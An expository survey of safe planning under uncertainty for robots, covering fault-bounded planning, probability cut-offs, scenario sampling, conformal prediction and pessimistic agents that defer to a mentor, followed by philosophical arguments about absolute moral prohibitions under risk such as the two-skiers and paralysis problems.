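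Limiting the number of faults can also make planning easier. In general, deciding whether a plan exists that reaches the goal whatever happens is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases need exponential time. Domshlak proves that if each action has only one intended outcome and the number of faults is limited, the problem is no harder than planning with fully predictable actions. A planner can follow the intended outcomes to the goal and check one recovery at a time, so with a limit of *k* faults it never needs to remember more than *k* unfinished recoveries. The advantage disappears when actions have two or more intended outcomes, as when the robot looks at an object to find out which of two kinds it is.

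Domshlak also translates these problems into ordinary planning problems, for which fast software exists. With a time limit of ten minutes, an ordinary planner found a plan or proved that none existed for all 30 tasks with one puncture, 27 with two and 28 with four. A planner built for uncertain outcomes did so for only eight of the untranslated one-puncture tasks.

A plan that tolerates *k* faults gives no guarantee after fault *k* + 1, and that fault becomes more likely as the task gets longer. If each action fails independently 1 per cent of the time, two or more faults occur in 0.4 per cent of runs with 10 actions, but in 26 per cent of runs with 100. Multiple faults are more likely still when they share a cause, because broken glass on the road can puncture several tyres almost as easily as one. The designer also has to decide how to count faults. Domshlak lets a single outcome count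 as several faults, so a double puncture may count as one fault or two towards the limit.

The agent can replan after each fault and reset its fault count to zero. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* combines such replanning with a limit on the number of faults, and reports that performance can stay near the optimum even when more faults occur than the limit allows. However, good average performance does not guarantee safety. On the grid without a stop action, a plan that tolerates one drift may let the agent drift into the corner (2,4). If the agent replans there and again allows for one drift, it finds no safe move.

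Jensen and colleagues tried one-fault planning on a model of NASA's Deep Space One probe that originally contained four kinds of error. They could include only two of these, because the probe's electrical system lacked the redundancy to recover from the others. The errors they left out were still foreseeable. Removing an outcome that no plan can survive lets the planner return a plan, but it doesn't make the real probe safer.

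### Ignoring improbable outcomes

If probabilities are available, the designer might ignore every outcome whose probability is below a cut-off, such as 0.1 per cent. Suppose a drive across a room has a 0.9 per cent chance of ending in a collision. That is above the cut-off, so the collision counts as foreseeable, and the requirement that every foreseeable outcome be safe rules out the drive.

Suppose a colleague describes the same drive in more detail and lists ten collisions, one for each piece of furniture, each with a probability of 0.09 per cent. All ten fall below the cut-off, so the rule permits the drive, although the robot is just as likely to hit something as before. Describing exactly where the robot might stop makes this worse, because each point on a continuous floor has a probability of zero and the cut-off removes them all.

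In ethics and risk analysis, the *de minimis principle* holds that sufficiently small risks can be ignored. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that it faces a dilemma. If people apply it to risks one at a time, it can allow them to ignore even a person's certain death, because a fine enough description divides that death into many improbable ways of dying. If they have to combine the risks first, they need to know about all the tiny risks, so people with limited time and information cannot use the principle.

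The planner could instead add up the probabilities of all outcomes that violate the same constraint and compare the total with the cut-off. Splitting the collision into ten outcomes would then make no difference. But this is a risk threshold for a single action, and the designer has to estimate the probability of every kind of collision, including the improbable ones that the cut-off was supposed to make it unnecessary to study. The result also still depends on whether the designer writes one constraint against all collisions or a separate one for each kind of obstacle.

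It is also possible to limit the total probability of what the planner drops. Suppose it drops the least likely outcomes first, as long as the total stays within 1 per cent, and suppose the drive also has a 0.5 per cent chance of a harmless skid:

| Description of the collision | Outcomes dropped | Drive permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| one outcome of 0.9% | the skid (0.5%) | no |
| ten outcomes of 0.09% each | all ten collisions (0.9%) | yes |

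Under both descriptions, the dropped outcomes have a total probability of at most 1 per cent, which limits the risk of the drive. But whether the robot may drive still depends on which description is used.

A more modest defence of a cut-off is that designers cannot list every outcome, so they have to stop somewhere. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against using a cut-off in a theory of how people ought to decide, but their argument leaves room for one as a practical rule about when to stop searching. A designer who uses a cut-off this way should apply it to broad groups of outcomes, such as "any collision", because any harm can look negligible if it is described finely enough.

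### Safety in sampled scenarios

The designer can also sample outcomes instead of listing them. In the *scenario approach*, the planner draws *N* random scenarios, each of which fixes everything uncertain about a run, such as the wind at every moment. It then applies the all-outcomes rule to this sample by choosing the best plan that is safe in all *N*.

A small sample of runs can miss a rare failure. The plan "right, right" on the grid fails in 0.5 per cent of runs, so 100 sampled runs have a 61 per cent chance of including no failures. With 1,000 runs, that chance falls to 0.7 per cent.

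The planner also searches for a plan that fits the sample, so it may find one that is safe in those scenarios by luck. How much this matters depends on how much freedom it has. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, consider plans described by *d* numbers and problems that are *convex*. This means that a mixture of two plans that are safe in a scenario is also safe in that scenario, and that the cost has a similar regularity. If

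*N* ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + *d*)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples, the chosen plan violates the constraints in at most a share ε of all scenarios. For ε = 1 per cent, β = one in a million and *d* = 10, the formula requires 4,764 scenarios.

The proof uses the fact that at most *d* scenarios determine the best plan, and the planner could discard the others without changing its choice. A cart makes this easy to see. If the only choice is how much weight the cart should bear, then *d* = 1 and the heaviest sampled load settles the matter. For general *d*, the chance of ending up with a plan whose risk exceeds ε is at most the chance that an event with probability ε occurs fewer than *d* times in *N* trials. Write *m* for *N*ε, the expected number of occurrences. A standard inequality for such sums, the Chernoff bound, shows that for *m* ≥ *d* this chance is at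 most

exp(−(*m* − *d*)²/(2*m*)) ≤ exp(*d* − *m*/2)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most β gives the formula. The inequality is loose, so the formula gives more scenarios than needed. A direct calculation for the same example gives only about 3,260.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of uncertain quantities or the shape of their distribution, but the scenarios must be independent draws from the conditions the robot will actually meet. If they come from a simulator in which floors are never wet, the guarantee covers only dry floors. Small limits also require many scenarios. For ε = one in a million, the formula gives about 48 million.

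Many planning problems are not convex. A robot may be able to pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, but averaging the two routes would take it into the obstacle. When there are finitely many candidate plans, a simpler argument works without convexity. A plan with a risk above ε passes *N* independent samples with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, so with *M* candidates, the chance that at least one such plan passes is at most *M*(1 − ε)ᴺ. This is no more than β if *N* ≥ (1/ε) ln(*M*/β). For example, choosing one of four moves for each of the grid's nine inner cells gives 4⁹ = 262,144 policies. With the same ε and β as before, 2,630 sampled runs are enough to test them all.

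### Prediction sets calibrated on data

*Conformal prediction* builds an outcome set from past prediction errors. Suppose a car has software that predicts where a pedestrian will walk. The designer proceeds as follows:

1. Record *N* runs. For each, find the largest distance at any moment between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions.
2. Sort these errors and take the *k*-th smallest as a radius *r*, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
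3. In a new run, treat every path that stays within *r* of the prediction as foreseeable, and choose a plan that is safe for all of them.

If the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the *N* + 1 errors, so it is at most the radius *r* with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 recorded runs and α = 10 per cent, *r* is the 90th smallest error. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the predictor is, but a worse predictor makes the radius larger.

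The number of runs limits how small α can be. If α is below 1/(*N* + 1), then *k* is greater than *N*, and the only valid set contains every path. With 99 runs, a designer can set α as low as 1 per cent. Setting α to one in a million requires at least 999,999 runs.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot's own movements. The planner has an approximate model of the robot, and calibration runs on the real system measure how far the robot strays from the model's predictions. The planner enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal region by the resulting radius, then plans as if the model were exact. The error for each calibration problem is the largest over all control sequences that solve the problem according to the model. The radius therefore holds for whichever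 of these sequences the planner picks, including one for which the model is too optimistic.

In the main simulation, a small quadrotor flew among five round obstacles. Its planner used a learned model whose training data did not include the random disturbances acting on the craft. When the required probability was 90 per cent, every plan the planner returned reached the goal without a collision. Planning without the safety margin succeeded on about 55 per cent of the same problems. When the required probability was 30 per cent, the success rate was still about 80 per cent, so the method was much more cautious than necessary. The planner also found plans for fewer problems as the required probability rose.

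The guarantee has two limitations. Natraj and colleagues tried only ten control sequences per calibration problem, because checking every sequence is impractical, and the planner may later choose one they didn't try that has a larger error. They also stress that the guarantee is an average over planning problems and doesn't apply to each problem separately. If the planner finds plans for only half of the problems, all the large errors could occur in that half. A 10 per cent failure rate over all problems would then mean a 20 per cent failure rate among the plans that the robot carries out.

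### When the robot's own behaviour changes the predictions

Calibration requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones, but a planner that uses the calibrated set may change the conditions. Suppose the designer records pedestrians while a car drives slowly and keeps well away from them. The prediction errors are small, so the set's radius is small. The planner then lets the car drive faster and closer, and pedestrians react in ways the records do not contain.

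Recording new data doesn't solve this, because the new radius leads to a new plan, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, propose a correction. They assume a known bound *L* on how strongly people react: if the car's controls change by at most *u* at any moment, a pedestrian's path changes by at most *Lu*. If *q* is the radius calibrated under the old plan, a safe radius for the new one is

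*r*(new) = *q* + *L* × (largest change in the controls)

The new plan depends on this radius, so the planner has to find both together. It can search for the smallest radius that is large enough for the plan it leads to. There is also a quicker formula if, through the change of plan, changing the radius by one metre shifts the other agents' paths by at most κ metres, with κ below 1. When *q* is no larger than the old radius, the new radius is

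*r*(new) = (*q* + κ*r*(old)) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with one quadcopter flying among five others, the old radius was 8 metres, the calibrated radius was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the formula gives a new radius of 3.82 metres. Without the correction, the planner would have switched to 1.31 metres immediately. After five updates, the radius was about 1 metre.

A simulation with a car and a pedestrian shows why the correction matters. The predictor modelled the pedestrian as walking straight ahead, but the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, more strongly the closer it came. The target was for 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths to stay inside the predicted set. With the correction, the set met the target throughout and its radius settled at about 0.78. When the planner recalibrated without the correction, the share of paths inside the set fell almost to zero in the early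 rounds before it recovered. The share also fell close to zero with a fixed radius of about 0.54, calibrated only once. In both cases the planner lost its guarantee, although a path outside the set does not necessarily mean a collision, especially when the pedestrian is stepping out of the way.

The quadcopter simulation is weaker evidence because no method caused a collision there, with or without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other craft reacted little to changes in the planner's behaviour because they had learned to avoid collisions.

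The correction is only as reliable as *L*, the bound on people's reactions. Data collected while the car drives slowly cannot show how pedestrians will react when it speeds up, so an estimate of *L* from such data may be too low. The method also needs an initial radius that is known to be safe. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3, although the radius also settled in the quadcopter simulation, which used 0.6.

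### From an outcome set to a risk threshold

With the scenario approach and with conformal prediction, the all-outcomes rule becomes a way of meeting a risk threshold. If a plan is safe for every path in a conformal set, it can fail only when the true path leaves the set, so

P(violation) ≤ P(the true path is outside the set) ≤ α

The theorem for the scenario approach guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − β, the sample leads to a plan with a risk of at most ε.

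The designer needs enough data from the right conditions, but no longer needs to know the probability of each outcome. The planner can use any method that handles a fixed set of outcomes, without calculating probabilities as it plans. But someone again has to choose an acceptable probability of harm and the period it covers.

### Keeping every plausible model of the world

The methods so far start from a single description of what can happen. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) instead defines an idealised agent that considers many complete models of the world. Each model gives the probabilities of observations and rewards after any history of actions. The agent starts with a prior weight for each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it gains experience.

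To choose an action, the agent keeps the most probable models until together they have more than a share λ of the total weight. If *K* is the set of models it keeps and *V*(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in model ν, it picks the policy that achieves

max over π of [ min over ν in *K* of *V*(π, ν) ]

With λ = 0.95, the agent ignores models that together have less than 5 per cent of the weight. A higher λ keeps more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

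Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, which can be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would obtain if both were correct. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero, but they give no bound on how long this takes.

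Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let *E* be such an event, and consider a model that agrees with the true world until *E* happens and then predicts a reward of zero for ever. If *w* is the prior weight of this model, then

P(the agent ever causes *E* for the first time) ≤ (1 − λ)/*w*

The proof uses the fact that the gloomy model makes exactly the same predictions as the true one until *E* happens, so their weights stay in the same ratio. The probability that the true model's weight ever drops to 1/*c* of its starting value is at most 1/*c*. If λ is high enough, the gloomy model therefore probably remains among those the agent considers. In that model, any action that causes *E* has a value of zero, so the agent will prefer any action with a positive worst-case value. If there is none, it asks the mentor.

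Nobody has to describe *E* to the agent or even know what it is. *E* only has to be simple enough to compute that the agent's set of models includes the pessimistic one. If the mentor would never cause *E*, then *E* will probably never happen.

But the required pessimism can be extreme. If the gloomy model has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the probability of *E* below 1 per cent requires 1 − λ to be at most one in 100 million. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a long time at the beginning can reduce the problem by raising the weight of the true model.

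The theorem covers harmless new events as well as harmful ones, since the agent cannot tell them apart. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster may also refuse to enter a room until the mentor has done so. Once an event has happened, the theorem no longer rules it out, however harmful it was, so a mentor who causes one minor collision removes this protection against minor collisions.

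The agent also differs from the all-outcomes rule in that it may accept a small probability of harm that every model agrees on, because it averages reward within each model and then takes the worst model's average. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent can be run only with very simple sets of models, and they present it as something for practical methods to approximate. They also assume that the true world is one of the agent's models.

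### Outcomes nobody has thought of

That last assumption fails if the world contains a possibility that no model includes. Economists call this *unawareness*. An unaware person gives the possibility no probability at all, which is different from giving it a low one.

*"Reverse Bayesianism"* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) studies how beliefs should change when a person discovers a new possibility. Under its axioms, the old possibilities lose probability to the new one, but the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose an agent on the grid thought a move had a 90 per cent chance of going as intended and a 5 per cent chance of drifting to each side. If it then discovers that it can also slip backwards, and gives this a probability of 1 per cent, the other probabilities become 89.1, 4.95 and 4.95 per cent.

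The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get. Keeping the old ratios between the other outcomes' probabilities can also be a mistake when the discovery is evidence about those outcomes. If the agent slipped backwards because there was oil on the floor, it will probably drift sideways more often too.

Under the all-outcomes rule, the planner doesn't need these probabilities, but it has other work to do when a new outcome appears:

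1. *Describe the outcome.* If the existing variables cannot express it, the designer must add one. The designer must also decide whether the new states violate a constraint.
2. *Decide where it can happen.* The robot observed the outcome after one action in one state, but other actions and states may produce it as well.
3. *Recompute the unsafe region.* A new outcome cannot make an unsafe state safe, so a planner that uses Prop-U can keep its old marks. It adds any new fail states, crosses off the actions that can now lead to a marked state, and continues spreading from there.
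4. *Replace the policy.* The old one may rely on actions that the rule now forbids, and there may be no safe policy left that reaches the goal.

For example, if the designer learns that a stop can slip by one cell, the number of safe cells in the grid falls from nine to five. An agent standing in one of the four removed cells at that moment is already in the unsafe region.

When an outcome occurs that a statistical method did not cover, the repair depends on where the method's data came from. If the scenarios came from a simulator that does not include the outcome, the designer has to change the simulator and draw all the scenarios again. A conformal set calibrated on real runs may still be valid, because its guarantee allows outcomes to fall outside the set about as often as they did during calibration. The guarantee fails if the new outcome occurred because conditions have changed since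 then.

An agent can also look for possibilities it has missed. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives the agent a special action for exploring, which may reveal useful actions it didn't know it had. Whether the agent can learn to act nearly as well as possible depends on the chance of a discovery at each attempt. If these chances add up to a finite total over infinitely many attempts, the agent may search forever and find nothing. For example, if the chance on attempt *t* is 1/(*t* + 1)², the probability of never making the discovery is one half. If the chance is 1/(*t* + 1), the total is infinite and the agent is certain to make the discovery eventually.

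A strict safety rule makes it difficult to explore unfamiliar actions, because nobody can list all their possible outcomes. Adding "something nobody has thought of" to every outcome set would acknowledge this, but the rule would then forbid every action, including stopping, because the unknown outcome might violate a constraint. The designer therefore has to leave it out of the sets and, if possible, estimate its probability separately.

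## Arguments about absolute prohibitions under risk

Some moral theories, which philosophers call *absolutist*, contain rules as strict as a planner's safety constraints. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives two examples. Kant held that people must keep their promises whatever the consequences, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Such rules are clear when people know exactly what they are doing, but people rarely have that knowledge. An absolutist who says that killing an innocent person is always wrong still has to decide whether to permit an act that has a 1 per cent chance of killing one.

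### Forbidding any chance of a violation

The strictest position is that any chance of a violation makes an act wrong. This is close to the all-outcomes rule, except that a person has to judge from her evidence instead of checking a list of outcomes as a planner does. Huemer points out that evidence almost never reduces a probability to zero. For example, whatever someone does today might break a promise she made years ago and has forgotten. If promises bind absolutely and any chance of breaking one makes an act wrong, then every option she has is wrong, including doing nothing.

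If people have a right not to be killed, and any risk of killing them violates it, nobody may drive a car. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) traces the debate to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which discussed the problem for theories of natural rights. Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that the problem extends well beyond absolutism, because most moral theories are about outcomes that are certain and provide no satisfactory way to judge a mixture of possible ones.

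Forbidding only acts that are certain to violate the rule is no better, because it would allow a man to fire into a crowd on the grounds that the bullet might miss everyone.

In practice, people avoid paralysis by ignoring most possibilities. Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that nobody can keep every uncertainty in mind, so people reduce uncertainty to probabilities, or even to plain beliefs such as "it will rain tomorrow". A designer who leaves an outcome off a planner's list makes the same kind of simplification for the planner. The paralysis objection therefore applies to a planner only to the extent that its list of outcomes is complete. The helicopter cannot act if its designer lists every gust, but the factory robot still can because its list has only a few alternative effects.

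Some absolutists try to keep the strict position by applying it to intentions. Under the *doctrine of double effect*, intentionally harming innocent people is always wrong, but harming them as a foreseen side effect can be permissible. A pilot may be unsure whether his bombs will kill civilians but certain that he does not intend them to. Huemer replies that the same uncertainty can arise about intended harm. If the pilot intends to kill a particular man who is probably a soldier but may be a civilian, he is certain of his intention but not of whether he is about to do something forbidden. The appeal to intentions has no counterpart for a planner, because a planner's constraints apply to states and not to the reasons for bringing them about.

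Moral prohibitions also differ from most planning constraints because people can generally obey them by doing nothing. A person can nearly always avoid killing this way, even if others then die, but a constraint on states, such as "nobody in the building is injured", can be violated while the robot stands still. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints are closer to moral prohibitions, because they forbid only violations that the agent itself causes.

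### Two skiers

A moderate absolutist can adopt a risk threshold for each act instead. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that this leads to contradictory advice. In their example, as Tarsney (2018) restates it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers on different paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. He believes he ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims but must never kill someone who is endangering them by accident. He doesn't know whether either skier is acting deliberately.

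Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and each skier independently has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Shooting the first skier has a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person. This is below the threshold, and ten lives are at stake, so the marksman ought to shoot.
2. The same is true of the second skier, whatever the marksman does about the first.
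3. Shooting both has a probability of 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 per cent of killing at least one innocent person. This is above the threshold, so he must not shoot both.

He ought to do each of two things but must not do both. This violates a principle that Huemer calls *Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong*: if each of two acts is right whether or not the agent also does the other, then doing both is right. The principle doesn't cover a bomb disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both, because each cut is right only if she leaves the other wire alone. The skiers' case is different because neither shot affects the other.

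Some absolutists would let the marksman kill a skier who accidentally threatens people, so Huemer prefers an example from criminal trials. Suppose that courts punish a defendant only if the probability of innocence is below 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of the 5 per cent threshold. If every conviction carries a risk just under this, the chance that the courts have punished at least one innocent person passes 5 per cent after about 1,026 convictions and is practically 100 per cent after a million.

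No threshold between 0 and 1 solves this problem, because small risks accumulate. Forbidding only acts that are certain to violate the prohibition also fails. If the marksman knows that exactly one of the two skiers is innocent, neither shot alone is certain to kill an innocent person, but firing both is. Only a threshold of zero, as in the all-outcomes rule, avoids the problem.

The argument also applies to planners, and it requires no assumptions about morality. A planner that limits the risk of each action may permit two short moves but forbid one long move that does the same thing. What it permits therefore depends on how the designer has divided the robot's behaviour into actions.

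### A reason for one threshold over another

Thresholds also look arbitrary. Tarsney asks why an act should be entirely innocent at a probability of 27 per cent and strictly forbidden at 28, and then offers a way to derive a figure. Someone has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house at the same time. Let *q* be the probability that he promised. Tarsney ranks the four possible results, putting a kept promise at the top and a broken one at the bottom, and compares the chance that each option turns out at least as well as each result:

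| Result at least as good as | Helping to paint | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| keeping a promise | *q* | 0 |
| enjoying the game, having promised nothing | *q* | 1 − *q* |
| painting, having promised nothing | 1 | 1 − *q* |
| breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |

If *q* is at least one half, painting is at least as good as going to the game in every row and better in some. Tarsney argues that going to the game is then irrational, because for every reason to go, painting offers an equal or greater chance of something at least as good. If *q* is below one half, the game is better in the second row, so the argument no longer applies.

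A 50 per cent threshold is far too lax for a judge who may be sentencing an innocent person. Tarsney accepts this and presents the figure as a minimum, to which an absolutist can add stricter requirements.

The derivation also depends on ranking a kept promise above an enjoyable afternoon. Planners normally treat a satisfied constraint as nothing special, and a robot earns no credit for each person it doesn't hit. If keeping the promise counts for no more than an ordinary afternoon of painting, the entry for painting in the second row falls to zero, and the game is ahead in that row unless the promise is certain. This simple version of the argument therefore gives a planner's designer no threshold at all. (Tarsney notes that the assumption becomes unnecessary if the agent is also uncertain enough about the background value of its options.)

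### Counting the risk to each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that duties of this kind are owed to individuals, so whether an act is permissible depends on whether a particular person can object to the risk it imposes on him. Each skier faces a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, even if the marksman shoots both. Nobody faces the combined risk of 7.84 per cent, because the two skiers do not make up an additional person. The marksman may therefore shoot both.

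This resolves the original case, but not cases where the risks fall on one person. Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions, each of which needs a separate drug that may harm her. If each drug has an independent 2 per cent chance of harming her, each is within a 5 per cent threshold, but the chance that at least one of the three harms her is 5.9 per cent. Under that threshold, the doctor may give each drug when it is considered separately, but may not give all three.

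Huemer's objection is more damaging, in my view of the three tactics he describes for ending a war. Set the threshold at 10 per cent:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person or suspected innocent | Innocent people killed on average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 | forbidden |
| bomb 500 people who have a 10% chance of all being civilians, and are otherwise all soldiers | 10% | 50 | may be permitted |
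| destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | may be permitted |

All three tactics would end the war and save many times more lives than they take. A rule based only on the risk to each individual forbids the tactic that will probably kill no innocent person, but can permit the one that is certain to kill a million, because choosing at random can make each person's risk small enough to be allowed.

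A planner's designer could copy the person-by-person approach by writing a separate constraint for each person, each with its own limit. With 100 workers and a limit of 0.1 per cent each, the robot could have up to a 9.5 per cent chance of injuring somebody, if the risks are independent. Whether that total matters depends on whether only individuals can object to a risk, which has no bearing on constraints that protect files or machinery. The question doesn't arise under the all-outcomes rule, because an action whose outcomes are safe for each worker is also safe for all of them together.

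### Counting single choices or whole courses of action

Hawley (2008), in *Moral absolutism defended*, keeps the threshold but applies it to everything the agent could do in the situation. The agent first eliminates every option whose risk is too high, then chooses among the rest, for instance by expected utility. The marksman can shoot neither skier, only the first, only the second, or both. He eliminates shooting both and shoots one. The advice is consistent, but ten people die because of the other skier, who is no more likely to be innocent than the one he shot.

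Lee-Stronach tests the method on thirty patients, all of whom a doctor must treat. Each has a 90 per cent chance of responding to drug A and a 10 per cent chance of responding to drug B, and either drug harms patients who do not respond to it. Giving everyone drug A has a 95.8 per cent chance of harming at least one patient, so it is ruled out even with a very lenient threshold of 95 per cent. Giving everyone drug B is worse. A second prohibition, against using a drug that is more likely to do harm than the alternative, rules out giving some patients drug A and others drug B. The doctor is left with no permitted option, although drug A is plainly the best choice for each patient.

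Planners that apply a limit to a whole plan already follow Hawley's approach, so they share its consistency but can also be left with no permitted options.

Applying the threshold to a sequence of acts also requires deciding whose acts to count. Huemer imagines a jury that once convicted a defendant who had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. If the limit is 5 per cent in total, that jury now needs 99 per cent certainty to convict, while a new jury needs only 95 per cent. If the convictions of all juries were counted together, the standard of proof would rise towards certainty over time. A robot that tracks the risk it has already taken is in the same position as the experienced jury, except that it has no defendant who can complain that another robot would have treated him differently.

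Tarsney instead judges each choice separately. On his view, the marksman may shoot both skiers because he may shoot each one. Jackson and Smith anticipated this by supposing that the marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that the marksman still makes two choices, since he controls separately whether each skier lives. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he makes a single choice with a 7.84 per cent risk, which exceeds the threshold, so he may not shoot. He may kill both with one bullet only if he could also have killed them one at a time, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

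He accepts it because he thinks absolutists must draw a strange line somewhere. If someone may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, it seems she may do so a thousand times, for different groups, although she will almost certainly kill somebody. It also seems to make no difference whether she takes all the risks at once by pressing a single button, or whether the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are sure to die. These steps lead the absolutist to accept killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000. The all-outcomes rule blocks the argument at the first step by forbidding the 1 per cent risk, but the paralysis objection applies to that same prohibition.

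### Measuring abnormality instead of probability

Most replies to these puzzles revise the account of rights. Martin Smith (2024) instead revises the account of risk in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishing how probable a harm is from how normal it would be for the harm to occur.

One simple way to build such a measure is to grade every outcome by how abnormal it is, and to give each event the grade of the most normal outcome in which it happens. The event "at least one of these two harms occurs" then has the same grade as the more normal of the two harms. If each act's harm is too abnormal to count, so is the harm from doing both acts, and the two-skiers problem does not arise.

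A measure like this would suit a designer drawing up an outcome set, since "normal enough to consider" is close to what people mean by foreseeable. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) discusses how, for absolutists who ignore small chances, the verdict can depend on how outcomes are described. This measure avoids that dependence, because splitting a collision into ten kinds leaves at least one kind as normal as the original collision. But grades of normality do not add up even when they should. A thousand acts may be almost certain to do harm between them, even if each does harm only in abnormal circumstances.

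### Priority without a prohibition

Huemer concludes that no consideration should have absolute priority over others. He extends the argument beyond prohibitions to claims about value, such as Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, like Mozart's music. If any chance of producing a masterpiece takes priority, all charitable money should go to art schools and none to people whose lives are barely worth living.

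Huemer would give each reason a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the reason applies. Suppose that killing one innocent person for certain is as bad as letting *W* others die. A 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent person then has a weight of 0.04*W*, and the marksman may shoot one skier to save ten people if *W* is below 250. Shooting both skiers saves twenty people and has a weight of 0.08*W*, so the limit is still 250 and the contradiction disappears. But the prohibition is no longer absolute. If *W* is 100, he may knowingly kill an innocent person to save 101 others. For a planner, this approach amounts to maximising expected utility, and the designer has to put a number on every kind of harm.

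Lee-Stronach thinks most absolutists can avoid this concession. He distinguishes theories that forbid an act because of what it is, regardless of the alternatives, from theories that forbid it because of how it compares with the alternatives. He argues that no decision rule of the first kind can satisfy a few modest conditions. They include that an act can be wrong without being certain to break the prohibition, and permissible without being certain to respect it. A comparative rule can satisfy the conditions, for example one that forbids any act with a higher expected number of violations than an available alternative. Under this rule, the doctor with thirty patients should give them all drug A.

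The all-outcomes rule judges each action without comparing it to the alternatives, so it is the kind of rule that Lee-Stronach's result rules out. Its defender can reject the result's condition that some risky acts are permissible, at least for risks on the list. A planner that minimises expected violations compares the options and always finds something to do. But if one option has no risk, the planner must choose it. Under this rule, the marksman would hold his fire and let twenty people die even if the skiers had only a one in a million chance of being innocent.

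*Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) examines the same problem for someone who would save one life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. In Lee-Stronach's summary, expected value theory can accommodate such priorities, provided there is a principled way to decide whether to evaluate single acts or sequences of acts. The verdict in the two-skiers case depends on that decision.

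### Defending a choice from each of its outcomes

Hansson proposes a procedure called *hypothetical retrospection*. The agent imagines having made a choice and reached each of the major foreseeable outcomes, and asks whether the choice was defensible given what she knew when she made it. She looks for an option she could defend in every such outcome.

Like the all-outcomes rule, the procedure covers every foreseeable outcome, but it tests the choice in hindsight from each outcome rather than testing the outcome itself.

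The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* takes its opening example from Frank Jackson. A doctor is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She could defend giving him drug A even if she later learned that B was the cure, but she couldn't defend giving him B if he died. The all-outcomes rule also selects drug A in this case.

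Now suppose that drug A causes a fatal reaction in one patient in ten million. The all-outcomes rule forbids the drug as soon as somebody lists the reaction. Even after a death, the doctor could still defend having prescribed it by pointing to the likely relief and the small risk. The procedure therefore avoids paralysis, but only by relying on a judgement about which risks are defensible, and it still needs a list of outcomes to look back from.

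### Hypothetical retrospection in a planner

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, turn the procedure into a calculation over policies. For each policy and each sequence of events it may lead to, their planner constructs an argument that it was right to follow the policy. An argument for one policy attacks an argument for another, according to some moral theory, if two conditions hold:

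1. The other policy's outcome violated the theory, or did worse by it, and this policy's outcome did not.
2. The other policy was also expected to do worse by the theory when the agent made the choice.

The second condition is what excuses bad luck. A policy's *non-acceptability* is the probability that it leads to an outcome open to such an attack, added up over the moral theories in use. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest figure. (The formula in the paper counts every attacking argument, so it can give a higher figure than this verbal definition when several arguments attack the same outcome.)

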